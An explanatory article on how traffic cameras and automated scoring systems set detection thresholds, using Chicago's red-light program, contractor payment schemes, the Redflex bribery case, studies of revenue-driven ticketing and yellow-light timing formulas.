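# When Automated Judgments Earn Money: How Traffic Cameras and AI Systems Set Their Thresholds, and What Keeps Them Fair

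## How an automated fine is made, and what it means for a threshold to drift

Automated enforcement uses sensors and software to detect possible breaches of a rule and to start a fine, a refusal or an accusation with no official on the spot. Red-light cameras and speed cameras are familiar examples. Newer systems use AI to recognize a phone in a driver's hand or to score an insurance claim for signs of fraud. All of these systems turn a measurement or score into a yes-or-no decision by comparing it with a detection threshold, which is the value at which the system treats an event as a violation, a fraud or a case to refuse. The deployer is the city, agency or company that uses the system and answers for its decisions. Somebody has to choose the threshold, and the choice often affects how much the deployer earns.

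Threshold drift is a change to a threshold, or a failure to correct an error in one, that the system's stated public purpose does not justify. Judging whether it has happened requires knowing how a fine is made. Chicago is a good example because its red-light program is large, dates from 2003, and is well documented. The city is also still adding other kinds of cameras. According to WTTW News' *Key City Panel Agrees to Expand Use of Cameras to Ticket Drivers* (2026), a city panel backed more automated ticketing of drivers who block bus and bicycle lanes, an effort that had produced nearly $4.5 million in fines since November 2024.

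### From the sensor to the fine

A radar unit tracks the speed and position of each vehicle approaching the intersection. According to the City of Chicago's *Automated Enforcement Program 2023 Annual Report*, a computer reads the traffic signal, whose timing it cannot change, and estimates whether the vehicle will keep going after the light turns red. The camera starts recording a vehicle only if it is moving at or above a trigger speed. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Red-Light Camera Program Review* (2014) gives this speed as 15 mph for the wire loops that the first contractor, Redflex, had buried in the road, and 13 mph for the radar of its successor, Xerox. City officials and Xerox called the two settings functionally equivalent.

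When a vehicle sets off the system, the cameras take two photographs and save twelve seconds of video. The first photograph must show the front tires short of the stop line, and the second must show the rear tires past it, both with the signal red. The Chicago Department of Transportation's *Automated Red-Light Camera Enforcement Violation Processing Methods & Criteria* (2018) adds two timing rules. The light must have been red for at least 0.3 seconds when the vehicle enters, and the yellow light before it must have lasted its full 3.0 or 4.0 seconds by the camera's measurement. The system drops every digit after the first decimal place, so a measured 3.09 seconds becomes 3.0, and 2.99 becomes 2.9 and fails.

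An employee of the contractor, the private firm that runs the cameras, then checks the record against the business rules, which are the written criteria for accepting or rejecting what a camera recorded. The reviewer must reject the event if the plate is illegible, if a police officer was directing the vehicle through, or if the vehicle crossed the line but never went through the intersection, made a full stop before a permitted right turn, or belonged to a funeral procession. A "rolling" right turn, with no full stop, counts as a violation.

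Each potential violation the contractor accepts goes to a second reviewer, which in 2014 was IBM, under a separate contract with the city's finance department. IBM's staff handled about 500,000 potential violations a year, looking at the same evidence and typing in the plate number again. Illinois law requires this kind of separation. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0364*, passed in 2023, a red-light determination in a city of a million or more must be approved by a serving or retired police officer, or by a trained technician who does not work for the first reviewer's employer. The city's annual report describes the same law as reserving the final determination for a city employee, which is stricter than the wording of that provision. In smaller towns the approver must be a serving or retired officer. Knowles and Green (2025), in *Chicago-area towns make millions from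 red light cameras*, found a single former policeman reviewing all the footage in the suburb of Hillside.

The city next looks up the vehicle's registered owner and mails a notice, normally within 90 days of the event. The fine is $100, and state law allows up to $100 more for late payment. The owner is liable even if someone else was driving, though the ticket does not go on a driving record. The notice is prima facie evidence, which means a hearing officer takes the facts in it as correct until someone rebuts them. The law treats an owner who neither pays nor contests in time as having admitted liability.

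An owner who contests the fine gets a hearing before an administrative law judge, in person, by mail or online, at no extra charge. The judge decides whether a violation was "more likely than not", based on the notice, the photographs, the video and the reviewer's certification. The city's list of what the judge sees does not include the camera's settings or maintenance history, though Illinois law lets hearing officers subpoena records. A driver caught only because the camera's trigger speed had drifted would probably look to the judge like any other driver who ran a red light.

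The city's figures for 2023 show how many cases survive each step. The percentages are calculated from its counts.

| Stage | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Events recorded | 2,068,121 | |
| Violations confirmed by reviewers | 732,976 | 35.4% |
| Tickets mailed | 688,043 | 93.9% |
| Hearings requested | 18,311 | 2.7% |
| Tickets overturned | 5,741 | 31.4% |

Reviewers throw out nearly two-thirds of what the cameras record, so the business rules affect who pays at least as much as the radar does. About 45,000 more confirmed violations led to no ticket in 2023, apparently mostly because the city could not match the plate to an address. People challenged 2.7 percent of all charges (the contest rate), and 31.4 percent of the challenged charges were canceled (the overturn rate). Neither figure gives the share of all tickets that were wrong, because people who contest are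 not a random sample and nobody held a hearing on the other 97 percent. The volume has since fallen slightly. *South Side gets 2.5X as many tickets per red-light camera*, from the Illinois Policy Institute, an advocacy group, counts 614,498 red-light tickets between October 2023 and September 2024.

### The settings behind the number of charges

In camera programs and AI systems, the settings to look at are the ones that let someone raise or lower the number of charges without changing the law.

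- The yellow interval. Chicago uses 3 seconds where the speed limit is 30 mph or lower and 4 seconds where it is 35 mph or higher, according to the City of Chicago's *Red Light Camera Enforcement*, the program's public page. A shorter yellow catches more drivers who were too close to stop. Mahmassani, Schofer and colleagues (2017), in *Chicago Red Light Camera Enforcement*, studied 152 of the city's cameras over six years and found fewer violations with a 4-second yellow than with a 3-second one, other things being equal.
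- The trigger speed. Lowering it brings in slow vehicles, such as those creeping around a right turn. Of the 1,353,862 violations in the same study, the researchers classed 372,333 as rolling right turns.
- The grace period, the time after the light turns red during which the city issues no ticket. Chicago's went from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds in 2017.
- The speed tolerance, which is how far over the limit a driver may go before a speed camera issues a ticket. Chicago's speed cameras start recording at 6 mph over. The fine is $35 from there and $100 from 11 mph over, after a first ticket that carries no fine.
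- The evidence rules. Strict ones protect people from mistaken identity, and they also let violations go. New York's camera contractor, Verra Mobility, discarded more than 40 percent of its pictures in one year, at a cost of over $100 million in fines by the city comptroller's estimate, according to Streetsblog NYC's *DOT Seeks New Camera Enforcement Contractor to Better Catch Obscured License Plates* (2024).
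- The AI score cut-off. A model that inspects images or files typically puts out a number for how strongly the input resembles a violation or a fraud, and the deployer picks the number above which it acts. Insurers, benefits agencies and advertising platforms all face a choice of this sort.
- The cut-off for sending a case to a human. Below it, nobody looks. If the deployer sets it very low, reviewers have to get through a flood of weak cases, and some may get less attention than they need. A system may also have an upper cut-off, above which it acts with no review at all.

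A driver can check how long a yellow light lasts with a stopwatch, but no one outside the program can check a trigger speed or a score cut-off unless the deployer publishes it or an auditor is given access.

### Wrongful charges and missed violations

A wrongful charge, which statisticians call a false positive, is a fine, refusal or accusation that the person did nothing to warrant. A missed violation, or false negative, is one that the system does not flag. Moving a threshold to reduce one of these errors increases the other, because the measurements of the innocent and the guilty overlap.

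Suppose a speed camera's readings can be off by 2 mph in either direction. If the city tickets every reading of 1 mph or more over the limit, some drivers who kept to the limit will get a ticket. If it tickets only readings of 3 mph or more over, none of them will, but a driver who was going 4 mph over may be recorded at 2 over and get no ticket. No threshold removes both errors. A more accurate radar would reduce both, and a careful second look at the evidence might too.

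Chicago's grace period shows the size of the trade-off in practice. Mahmassani and colleagues sorted violations by how long the light had been red. In their sample, moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds would have removed between 110,437 and 152,941 tickets, or 8 to 11 percent of all violations, depending on how the count treats vehicles recorded at exactly 0.3 seconds. The effect also depends on where the threshold starts. There were 34,964 violations between 0.3 and 0.4 seconds into red and 99,275 between 0.7 and 0.8, so moving the threshold across the later interval would have affected almost three times as many violations.

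Those early tickets were not legally wrongful, since the light was red. The argument that they were unfair rests on what traffic engineers call the dilemma zone, where a driver who sees yellow is too close to stop but too far away to reach the intersection before red. Mahmassani and colleagues found that violations in the first second of red increased between 2010 and 2015 while other kinds declined, and took this as a sign that even careful drivers get caught. I would not rely much on that inference, and apparently they didn't either, since they suggest elsewhere in the study that drivers may simply have been taking more risks.

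The stronger argument is about safety. Northwestern University's *Chicago's Red Light Camera Program Has Significant Safety Benefits* (2017), a summary of the same research, reports that ticketing drivers who run the light within fractions of a second after it turns red might not provide significant safety benefits. If the camera is meant to prevent crashes, a $100 fine that prevents hardly any is difficult to defend, even if the light was red.

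The city accepted the advice, though transportation officials estimated that it would lose $17 million in revenue that year, The Washington Times (2017) reported. The study's sample suggests a much smaller loss. Eleven percent of the 572,270 tickets the city issued in 2013 is about 63,000, or $6.3 million at $100 each. Late penalties could explain part of the difference, but the officials must have used other figures as well.

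### Three histories behind the word "drift"

The most serious accusation is that somebody changed a setting to raise money. Higher revenue after the change does not prove this, because a change made purely for safety could also raise revenue. An accuser needs evidence of purpose, such as an email, a contractor's proposal that promotes the new setting by the revenue it would bring in, or a budget that includes the expected revenue before any engineer has studied the intersection. A dated log of who changed what, and on whose order, will rarely settle the motive, but without one it is hard to know whom to ask.

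A deployer can also change a setting for a reason other than money and earn more as a side effect. A lower speed tolerance beside a school, for example, may protect children and bring in fines. If the stated public purpose justifies the change, it is not threshold drift, however much money it raises. It is drift if the real reason was something else, such as making the contractor's work easier, even if nobody was seeking revenue. The evidence that a change served its public purpose is a reason written down beforehand, a prediction specific enough to be proved wrong (fewer injury crashes at these sites within two years), and a later measurement to test it.

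It also helps to know whether the same deployer will make changes that cost it money. Chicago did in 2017, when it lengthened its grace period from 0.1 seconds. Its transportation commissioner, Rebekah Scheinfeld, told reporters that the longer grace period "gives the benefit of the doubt to well-intentioned drivers", according to CBS News. The change counts in the city's favor, but it doesn't explain why the grace period had been so short, when the study's lead author thought 0.3 or 0.4 seconds more consistent with practice across the country.

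Another kind of error persists because nobody who could fix it loses anything from it. Such an error need not be intended, so a search for incriminating emails will probably find nothing. The useful evidence is raw data that shows when the error began, a contract or job description that made somebody responsible for noticing it, and a comparison with how quickly the same people repaired faults that did cost them money. Records matter as much here as in a case of deliberate tampering. Chicago's inspector general found that the trigger speed at one approach had fallen from 15 mph to as low as 5 mph for seven weeks in 2011, which added 1,618 tickets, but could not rule out intent because some maintenance records no longer existed.

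A threshold can drift against the public by producing too few charges as well as too many. A company that sells advertising and also screens it for fraud earns money from every fraudulent advertisement its filter lets through, so a cut-off that is too lenient benefits the company while the people the advertisers cheat bear the loss. In a city camera program, the incentive is usually to issue more charges, since a missed violation is a missed fine, but neglect can outweigh that incentive. The same inspector general estimated that a broken detector in one Chicago turn lane, which the city failed to repair, had missed as many as 45,444 violations over four and a half years, worth about $4.5 million to the city.

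## Tracing who earns more when more people are charged

A contract and a budget will usually show who gains when a threshold leads to too many people being charged. The relevant figure is how much each party earns from one more charge. Total earnings can mislead, since one contractor may collect millions from a program but earn nothing from an extra ticket, while another with a small monthly invoice may keep the entire next fine.

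### What the contractor earns from one more ticket

Per-ticket pay gives the contractor a fixed sum for each ticket issued or paid. San Diego's contractor received $70 for every paid ticket when the fine was $271, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. Other places have given contractors a share of the fines, which works in much the same way. *Caution* (Madsen and Baxandall, 2011), a report critical of privatized traffic enforcement, describes a contract that gave the contractor half of the red-light camera revenue in Suffolk County, New York. Baton Rouge kept 65 percent of a fine paid after the first notice but only 55 percent after a second, so its contractor earned more when drivers paid late.

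Both forms reward any setting that produces more tickets, regardless of its effect on safety. When Baton Rouge set its cameras to detect rolling right turns, recorded violations more than quadrupled within a month. A contractor that earns only on paid tickets has some reason to throw out poor photographs, because a driver with a good defense may not pay. But this doesn't protect drivers from a wrong setting when the photograph is clear.

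Under a flat fee, the city pays a fixed sum per camera or per month, whatever the number of tickets. Sacramento's contract with Redflex, for example, set fees of $3,750 to $4,200 a month for each approach at its first 20 intersections. The contractor earns nothing more from an extra ticket, but it does earn more from an extra camera or a renewed contract, so it may still want the program to please a city that is short of money.

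Some cities wanted a flat fee without the risk of paying more than the cameras brought in, so contractors offered them "cost-neutral" contracts. Under these contracts, the city owes a monthly fee but may put off paying whatever the fines do not cover. In effect, the contractor's fee is capped at what the fines bring in. Suppose a small program collects $100 per ticket and has agreed either to split the fines equally with the contractor, to pay a flat $5,000 a month, or to pay $5,000 a month on cost-neutral terms. The table shows what each side would have at the end of the month, ignoring the city's other costs.

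| Paid tickets | Half share: contractor / city | Flat fee: contractor / city | Cost-neutral: contractor / city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $1,500 / $1,500 | $5,000 / –$2,000 | $3,000 / $0 |
| 60 | $3,000 / $3,000 | $5,000 / $1,000 | $5,000 / $1,000 |
| 120 | $6,000 / $6,000 | $5,000 / $7,000 | $5,000 / $7,000 |

At 30 tickets, the next one is worth the full $100 to the cost-neutral contractor, twice what it would get from a half share. From the 51st ticket on, each is worth nothing to it. A cost-neutral contract therefore works like a flat fee when a program issues many tickets, and like an extreme form of per-ticket pay when it issues few. Contract terms can shift the point where the contractor stops earning more from each ticket. Citrus Heights, California, kept the first $8,500 each month before Redflex received anything. Tallahassee had to put any surplus toward what it still owed from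 earlier months, so after a run of low-revenue months, the contractor earned money even from the later tickets in a busy month.

Cost-neutral terms can affect the choice of sites, as they did in Roseville, California. The city proposed a set of intersections in 2008. According to a police spokeswoman, Redflex replied that it could not find any that would be financially feasible on those terms unless the city also ticketed rolling right turns. The city refused, and the contract ended before any cameras went up.

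Critics sometimes misread these clauses. A clause in Redflex's contract with Bell Gardens, California, lets the company withdraw the cost-neutral protection if the city "fails to maintain the minimum yellow light change interval" of a national engineering body. The clause penalizes yellow lights that are too short, but Madsen and Baxandall, who quote it, warn that the contract could penalize the city for lengthening a yellow light.

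Share-of-savings pay is the equivalent of per-ticket pay for systems that refuse money instead of demanding it. A firm that reviews requests for medical treatment may keep part of what its refusals save the insurer. At 10 percent, refusing a $2,000 scan would earn the firm $200 whether or not the patient needed the scan. The client can require the firm to return its share whenever an appeal succeeds, but how much this matters depends on how many people appeal. If a contractor in Chicago's red-light program had been paid per ticket in 2023 and had to refund its fee for every overturned ticket, it would have lost only about 0.8 percent of its income, even though nearly a third of the drivers who asked for a hearing won.

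### The city's own stake

In the table, the city keeps $50 of each additional $100 fine under the half share and all of it under the flat fee. Switching to a flat fee therefore removes the contractor's incentive to issue more tickets but increases the city's. The city can also lose money under a flat fee if a camera issues few tickets, which gives it a reason to want more tickets there.

Chicago had this arrangement for the first decade of its camera program. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that neither Redflex's pay nor Xerox's depended on the number of tickets. Redflex received between $3,250 and $5,000 a month for each camera system, depending on the contract. At $100 a fine, 33 to 50 paid tickets a month covered that fee. From November 2003 to September 2014, the city issued 5.0 million tickets and took in over $520 million. It paid Redflex $126 million over ten years. The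 city had other costs, including the second reviewer, but it clearly had far more to gain from additional tickets than its contractor did.

The city's monitoring is at least consistent with that. Each month, its transportation department looked at the ten camera systems that produced the most tickets and the ten that produced the fewest, and focused on those that were broken or unusually quiet. It did not look for sudden increases, so a camera that issued too few tickets was more likely to get attention than one that issued too many. Staff told the inspector general that they had seen their job as keeping the systems running, which may be the whole explanation.

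Not every program makes money. The California State Auditor's *Red Light Camera Programs* (2002) examined seven local governments and found that only San Diego and Oxnard had earned significant revenue. By contrast, Colle Santa Lucia, a village of about 350 people in the Italian Dolomites, took in €1,265,822 from a single speed camera over three years, or about €3,600 per resident, according to 9colonne's *Speed cameras a cash cow for Italy's small municipalities*. An investigator needs the program's net revenue as a share of the deployer's budget, because income that is negligible for a large city might pay for most of a village's services.

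### The Redflex bribes

In the criminal case over Chicago's cameras, the payments depended instead on the number of cameras. John Bills, an assistant transportation commissioner, managed the program from its start until he retired in 2011. Redflex hired Bills's friend Martin O'Malley as a contractor and paid him bonuses as the city added cameras. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General, O'Malley testified that he often stuffed the bonus money into envelopes and gave it to Bills over meals at Chicago restaurants. The city paid Redflex about $25 million between 2004 and 2008, then awarded it a $33 million contract without competition and a $66 million contract for nearly 250 more cameras.

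Prison Legal News' *Red-Light Camera Company to Pay $20 Million Settlement to City of Chicago* reports that Bills received $2,000 for each of the 384 cameras. That would total $768,000, more than the $570,000 in cash and other benefits that prosecutors alleged in the indictment, so the rate may not have applied to every camera, but on either figure he was earning a commission on installations.

A jury convicted Bills on all 20 counts in January 2016, including bribery, extortion and mail fraud, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison, according to *Former City of Chicago Transportation Official Sentenced to Ten Years for Corruption*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois. Redflex's former chief executive, Karen Finley, received 30 months and had to pay over $2 million in restitution, according to the same office's *Former Redflex CEO Sentenced To 30 Months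 For Corruption*. O'Malley got a shorter sentence. In February 2017 Redflex agreed to pay the city $20 million.

None of this shows that anyone changed a camera's settings to produce more tickets. Bills and Redflex gained from each camera regardless of how many drivers it caught. If the bribes harmed drivers, they most likely did so by influencing where the cameras were placed. Auditors in 2013 could not confirm the city's claim that it had placed them according to crash rates. The bribes may also have bought Redflex some leniency, since for most of the contract the official responsible for enforcing it was taking the company's money.

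### Budget shortfalls and ticketing

Economists have tested whether governments enforce traffic law harder when they need money. Garrett and Wagner (2009), in *Red Ink in the Rearview Mirror*, followed counties in North Carolina from 1990 to 2003 and found significantly more tickets in the year after revenue fell. They estimated that a 10 percent decrease in revenue growth, where growth was negative, raised the growth rate of tickets by 6.4 percent. Ticketing did not fall after revenue rose. Su (2020), in *Taxation by Citation?*, studied traffic fines in California counties from 2004 to 2015 and found the same one-way pattern, according to the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that has reviewed this research. If cities use cameras the same way, a setting they change in a bad year could stay in place long after the budget recovers.

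Hard times may change how people drive as well as how much money the county has, so more tickets could simply reflect more violations. *More Tickets, Fewer Accidents* (Makowsky and Stratmann, 2008) uses a better measure of need. Massachusetts limits how much a town can raise from property tax, and a town that wants more must ask its voters in a referendum. Towns could also keep half of the money from traffic fines. The study treated the referendums as a sign of a shortfall and compared them with monthly ticket counts in over 300 towns between April 2001 and January 2003.

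The more money voters had refused, the more tickets the police wrote. Even when voters approved the increase, ticketing rose if the town had asked for more than about $750,000. The published coefficients imply about six extra tickets a month at the average approved amount of about $1.03 million, in towns that averaged 82. Much of the rise in ticketing came from drivers who lived elsewhere and could not vote in the town. Officers became more likely to ticket these drivers than to let them off with a warning.

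The same study found that the extra tickets made the roads safer, with each additional 100 tickets preventing about 14 crashes by its main estimate. That estimate depends on the assumption that a referendum affects crashes only through ticketing. A town short of money might also neglect its roads, but that would cause more crashes and so hide part of the benefit. Makowsky and Stratmann's result is awkward for both sides of the argument about cameras, because the police were responding to a need for revenue and the public seems to have been better off for it. Showing that enforcement was motivated by revenue therefore doesn't settle whether it did any good.

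Whether the city keeps the money appears to matter a great deal. Mughan and Singla (2023), in *Police issue more traffic tickets when cities need revenue*, studied Indiana, where cities learn how much property tax they may collect only after they have finished their budgets. Some then face an unplanned shortfall, in the worst case 48 percent of the expected property tax. Police in these cities wrote more tickets only if the city had its own court, which lets it keep a large part of the fines. Elsewhere, the county and the state divide the money. For each 1 percent increase in need, judges in cities with their own courts also waited three fewer days before suspending the license of a driver who had not paid.

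A city that sets up its own court may already have been keener on fines, so comparing cities with and without their own courts is not a perfect experiment. The same doubt applies to Mughan (2020), who found that cities with courts raise more from fines and fees than cities without. The Reason Foundation reports the difference as 62 to 98 percent, across 7,609 cities. The Indiana study is stronger because it looks at how each kind of city reacts to a shock it did not choose.

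Harvey (2020), in *Fiscal Incentives in Law Enforcement*, argues that counting tickets is the wrong way to test whether fine revenue influences policing, because drivers slow down when police watch a road more closely, and there may be no more tickets than before. Her evidence comes from Saskatchewan, where from 1999 the province directed the police's traffic enforcement in small towns. The province kept all the fines from towns with fewer than 500 people but only a quarter of the fines from larger towns. Towns just above and just below 500 people should otherwise be much alike, so a sudden difference between them can be attributed to the rule.

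Ticket rates did not differ at the line, but accidents did. Towns just below it had about four accidents a year, and towns just above it, where the province earned less, had about three more. Harvey infers that the police put more effort into the towns where the province earned more. She did not observe that effort, and the size of the effect is uncertain because only 119 towns were under the rule and few were close to the line. Even so, she is right that a steady ticket count does not rule out tighter enforcement, and an investigator who has only ticket counts will miss some important cases.

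### From police officers to cameras

None of these studies isolates camera tickets, and their effect sizes should not be applied to a camera program. An officer in Massachusetts could see an out-of-town address on a driver's license and decide to issue a fine instead of a warning. With cameras, that discretion belongs to the people who select the sites, the trigger speed, the speed tolerance and the business rules, and each of their decisions applies to every driver who passes. The effect of a budget shortfall would probably appear as a jump on the day someone changed a setting, whereas with officers it is spread over thousands of separate decisions.

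Officials who manage a city's money will probably respond to camera revenue as they have to revenue from police tickets. The Reason Foundation quotes an exchange from a federal investigation of Ferguson, Missouri, where the finance director wrote to the police chief in March 2010 that "unless ticket writing ramps up significantly before the end of the year" it would be hard to raise collections. The chief replied that he expected fines to increase once he had hired more officers, and that he was looking at new shift schedules. A finance director with a camera program could write the same email, and the recipient would not need to hire anyone, because cameras are hardly limited by officers' time, as police ticketing is.

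Cameras may also avoid one drawback of using police to raise revenue. According to the Reason Foundation, a study of 5,935 cities and townships found that those that relied more on fines solved a smaller share of their violent and property crimes, mainly in places with fewer than 28,000 people. Cameras take up much less police time, so there is less reason to expect them to have this effect.

Officials have to think about voters as well as revenue. Bracco (2017), in *A Fine Collection*, found that Italian mayors issued fewer tickets before elections and collected a smaller share of the fines they issued. Elections might restrain a camera program in a city where most drivers are residents, but they would do much less to protect drivers passing through a village on a main road.

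### What happened when the payment rules changed

California has the longest record of trying to fix the contractor's incentive by law. In 2001 a San Diego court found that paying contractors by the ticket undermined the integrity of the system, according to *California Cities Violate Flat Rate Contract Law*, from the website TheNewspaper.com. In response, the legislature banned paying camera suppliers by the number of tickets or as a percentage of the revenue (California Vehicle Code, *Section 21455.5*, 2024). The ban exempted contracts from before 2004 until a city renewed, extended or amended them.

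Contractors and cities then turned to cost-neutral terms. At least fourteen cities signed such contracts, and the number later reached at least forty, according to the same site's *California Appellate Court Declares Red Light Camera Contracts Illegal*. Appellate judges in Orange County ruled that these contracts broke the ban, and judges in San Mateo County agreed, overturning a driver's $387 conviction for a right turn on red. Madsen and Baxandall noted in 2011 that the California rulings against cost neutrality were unpublished, so they set no precedent for other courts. The dispute was over whether a fee that depends on ticket revenue only up to a cap is "based on" the number of tickets, which in economic terms it plainly is in any month when fines fall short of the cap.

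Washington, D.C., reversed its own reform more openly. It moved from revenue sharing to a flat fee in 2002, after critics said the program was about profit. In 2005, when it was considering more speed cameras, it agreed to pay the contractor roughly $20,000 extra for each 2,500 tickets above 53,750 a month, or about $8 a ticket. The contract's justification was that the new cameras might greatly increase the volume of work, and processing a ticket does cost money. But a payment that only covers that cost gives the contractor no reason to want more tickets, so an auditor should compare the actual processing cost with the $8.

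It is hard to say whether the Californian ban reduced wrongful charges. In 2008 the California Court of Appeal, in an opinion by Justice McConnell, rejected a challenge to contingent fees partly because it had no evidence that they led to more tickets than flat rates. That lack of evidence does not prove that contingent fees make no difference. A fair test would compare the rejection rate, the right-turn share and the trigger speed at the same cameras before and after a change of contract.

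San Diego suspended its camera program in June 2001. The California State Auditor found that accidents caused by red-light running then rose 14 percent citywide, based on four months of data. Four months in one city is limited evidence, but it fits with the auditor's finding that such accidents had fallen by between 3 and 21 percent in five of the places it studied. Cameras run by a contractor with a bad incentive may still prevent crashes, which is a reason to change the contract before giving up the cameras.

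Illinois, Michigan, Rhode Island and Tennessee banned police ticket quotas but did not change who received the money from fines. The Reason Foundation reports that the bans barely affected officers' behavior and that the number of tickets per month rose slightly. This suggests that rules about methods do little if the pressure behind them remains.

California has also tried to address the deployer's financial stake. Its older law bars public agencies from considering revenue, beyond recovering their costs, when they decide whether to install or operate a camera system. This is nearly unenforceable because an official can consider revenue without writing it down. Compliance with a newer law is easier to check. According to *California's Red-Light Camera Law* (2026), a flyer from Verra Mobility, which sells these systems, fines that used to go to the general fund must now pay for traffic calming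 or safer street infrastructure, and the fine for a first offense drops from nearly $500 to $100. The law also requires public reports.

The Indiana results suggest that restricting how the money can be spent should weaken the motive, but how much depends on how the city manages the rest of its budget. A city that already spends $2 million a year on safer streets could put $1 million of fines into that budget and move $1 million of its own money out to spend on anything it likes. It would then gain as much from the fines as if they were unrestricted. An auditor can check whether the city's own spending on street safety fell when the fines arrived.

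### Penalties for poor work

A contract can also charge the contractor for mistakes. Chicago required a minimum share of the events its contractor accepted to be "enforceable images", meaning good enough to support a ticket. The minimum was 85 percent over 30 days for Redflex and 90 percent for Xerox. If the contractor fell short, the city was supposed to deduct damages from its next payment. The city told the inspector general that it had never charged Redflex any damages. It charged Xerox $28,867 for missing performance targets in the first year of its contract, up to September 2014. That contract was worth $44 million over five years, so the charge was about a third of 1 percent of an average year's pay.

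Even if strictly enforced, a requirement of this kind checks only whether a second reviewer, applying the same business rules to the same evidence, agrees with the first. That should discourage careless review, but it would not have caught the faulty trigger speed of 2011, because the cameras had photographed the extra drivers crossing on red and the images were presumably as enforceable as any others.

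Walnut, California, had a clause with the same 10 percent margin but the opposite effect. Under its contract with Redflex, the city could be penalized if it waived more than 10 percent of the potential violations the company identified. The cost of a weak case, which in Chicago was to fall on the contractor, might therefore fall on the city, giving Walnut's police a financial reason to approve doubtful cases. A city that waives citations can end up paying its contractor. After voters in Baytown, Texas, decided that a red-light ticket required a uniformed officer at the intersection, the city began waiving many of the camera's citations. Its contractor, American Traffic Solutions, sued, and the city paid $1 million to settle and have the cameras removed early.

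Chicago's contracts required Redflex to check each camera system's activity every day for anomalies, a duty aimed at faults like the 2011 one. But the contracts never defined an anomaly, and the city had no record of ever asking to see the results.

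## Working out where the threshold should sit

To judge whether a threshold has drifted, we need to know where it should be. Engineers have a formula for how long a yellow light should last, and most of the dispute is about which speed to put into it. There is no such formula for the threshold on an AI score, so somebody has to decide how many missed violations to accept to avoid one wrongful charge.

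### The formula for a yellow light

The standard formula gives the shortest yellow that leaves a driver a fair choice between stopping and going on. The National Academies print it as

Y = t + v / (2a + 2Gg)

Y is the yellow interval in seconds, and t is the time a driver takes to notice the light and react, normally 1 second. v is the approach speed in feet per second (1 mph is about 1.47), and a is the braking rate, usually 10 feet per second per second, which most drivers find comfortable. G is the acceleration due to gravity, 32.2 in the same units as a, and g is the slope of the road as a fraction, positive uphill and negative downhill.

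The reasoning goes back to a 1960 paper by Gazis, Herman and Maradudin, which defined the dilemma zone, according to the Transportation Pooled Fund Program, a federal research scheme. On a level road, a car going 30 mph, or 44 feet per second, travels 44 feet before the driver brakes and another 97 feet while braking, so it needs 141 feet to stop. A driver closer than that when the light turns yellow has to keep going, and at worst has 141 feet to cover, which takes 3.2 seconds. A yellow of that length leaves no dilemma zone at that speed, because every driver can either stop or reach the intersection before the light turns red. Stopping takes longer, 5.4 seconds, though people sometimes confuse the two times.

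On a level road, the formula gives a yellow light of 3.2 seconds at 30 mph, 3.6 at 35 and 4.3 at 45. A 5 percent downhill slope raises the 30 mph figure to 3.6. Chicago's two fixed yellow-light times compare with the formula as follows.

| Speed limit | Formula at the limit | Formula at the limit plus 7 mph | Chicago's yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 2.8 s | 3.4 s | 3.0 s |
| 30 mph | 3.2 s | 3.7 s | 3.0 s |
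| 35 mph | 3.6 s | 4.1 s | 4.0 s |
| 45 mph | 4.3 s | 4.8 s | 4.0 s |

Chicago's yellow lights are about the right length on 35 mph streets but too short on 30 mph streets, where most of its cameras are. In the sample that Mahmassani and colleagues studied, the average speed limit was 30.5 mph, and only about one camera in twenty had the longer yellow.

The City of Chicago says its timing lets a driver at or below the speed limit react and stop safely, which is nearly true. Stopping from 30 mph under a 3-second yellow takes braking at 11 feet per second per second, slightly harder than the formula assumes. The city also points out that its yellows fall within the federally recommended 3 to 6 seconds. Its claim to follow the recommendations of the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE), the professional body behind the formula, is much weaker. WBEZ's *Are Chicago's shorter yellow lights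 unsafe, or just unfair?* cites a 2012 survey of more than 200 transportation agencies in which only 6 percent timed their yellows the way Chicago does, while almost 40 percent used the ITE equation even though no federal rule required it.

### Posted speed or measured speed

The formula requires cars' actual approach speed. Engineers normally use the 85th percentile, the speed that 85 percent of drivers do not exceed. ITE's *An Update on Traffic Signal Change and Clearance Intervals* (2023) recommends measuring it, or adding 7 mph to the speed limit if there are no measurements. On a 30 mph street, adding 7 mph gives a yellow light of 3.7 seconds, 0.7 seconds longer than Chicago allows. That difference is seven times the 0.1 seconds at issue in the city's dispute over 2.9-second yellows.

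For an intersection with a red-light camera, measured speed seems a better basis for timing the signals than the speed limit. A driver doing 37 mph who has no good option when the light changes is a danger to everyone crossing, whoever is to blame. A city could object that it shouldn't have to adjust its signals for people who speed, but it can use a speed camera to fine them.

Chicago's 0.3-second grace period gives a driver on a 30 mph street a total of 3.3 seconds from the start of yellow. That is enough for someone driving at the limit, but 0.4 seconds too short for someone driving 37 mph. Before 2017, the total was 3.1 seconds, which was too short even at the limit. ITE cautions against enforcing red lights with zero tolerance because its formula depends on so many assumptions about how people drive.

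Chicago also argues that longer yellows would slow traffic. WBEZ looked at an intersection where a 3-second yellow is followed by one or two seconds of red in all directions. Engineering practice would call for 3.7 seconds of yellow and about half a second of all-red. Yellow and all-red together last 4 or 5 seconds under the city's timing and about 4.2 under the recommended timing, so the city could lengthen the yellow and shorten the all-red while barely slowing traffic. Davey Warren, a former federal highway engineer, told WBEZ that the current timing was probably safe, but that the city was "basically entrapping drivers into running red lights".

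### Drivers who are turning

So far the driver has been going straight. Someone turning left has to slow down first, and so takes longer to reach the line. Mats Järlström, an Oregon man whose wife had received a red-light ticket while turning, worked out how to allow for this. He wanted to add to the equation, as Gizmodo explains, and had no quarrel with the rest of it. In August 2019 an ITE panel heard an appeal from him and several engineers and agreed with part of it, according to The Drive. ITE published new guidance in February 2020 with an extended equation based on his work:

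Y = t + (v − u) / (a + Gg) + u / (2a + 2Gg)

The new symbol, u, is the speed at which the car enters the intersection. ITE uses 20 mph for a left turn if nobody has measured it. The second term is the time the driver spends slowing from v to u, and the third is the time needed to cover the rest of the stopping distance at u. If the driver doesn't slow down, u equals v and the formula reduces to the old one. The left-turn yellow rises from 3.2 to 3.9 seconds for a car approaching at 30 mph, and from 4.7 to 6.9 seconds at 50 mph.

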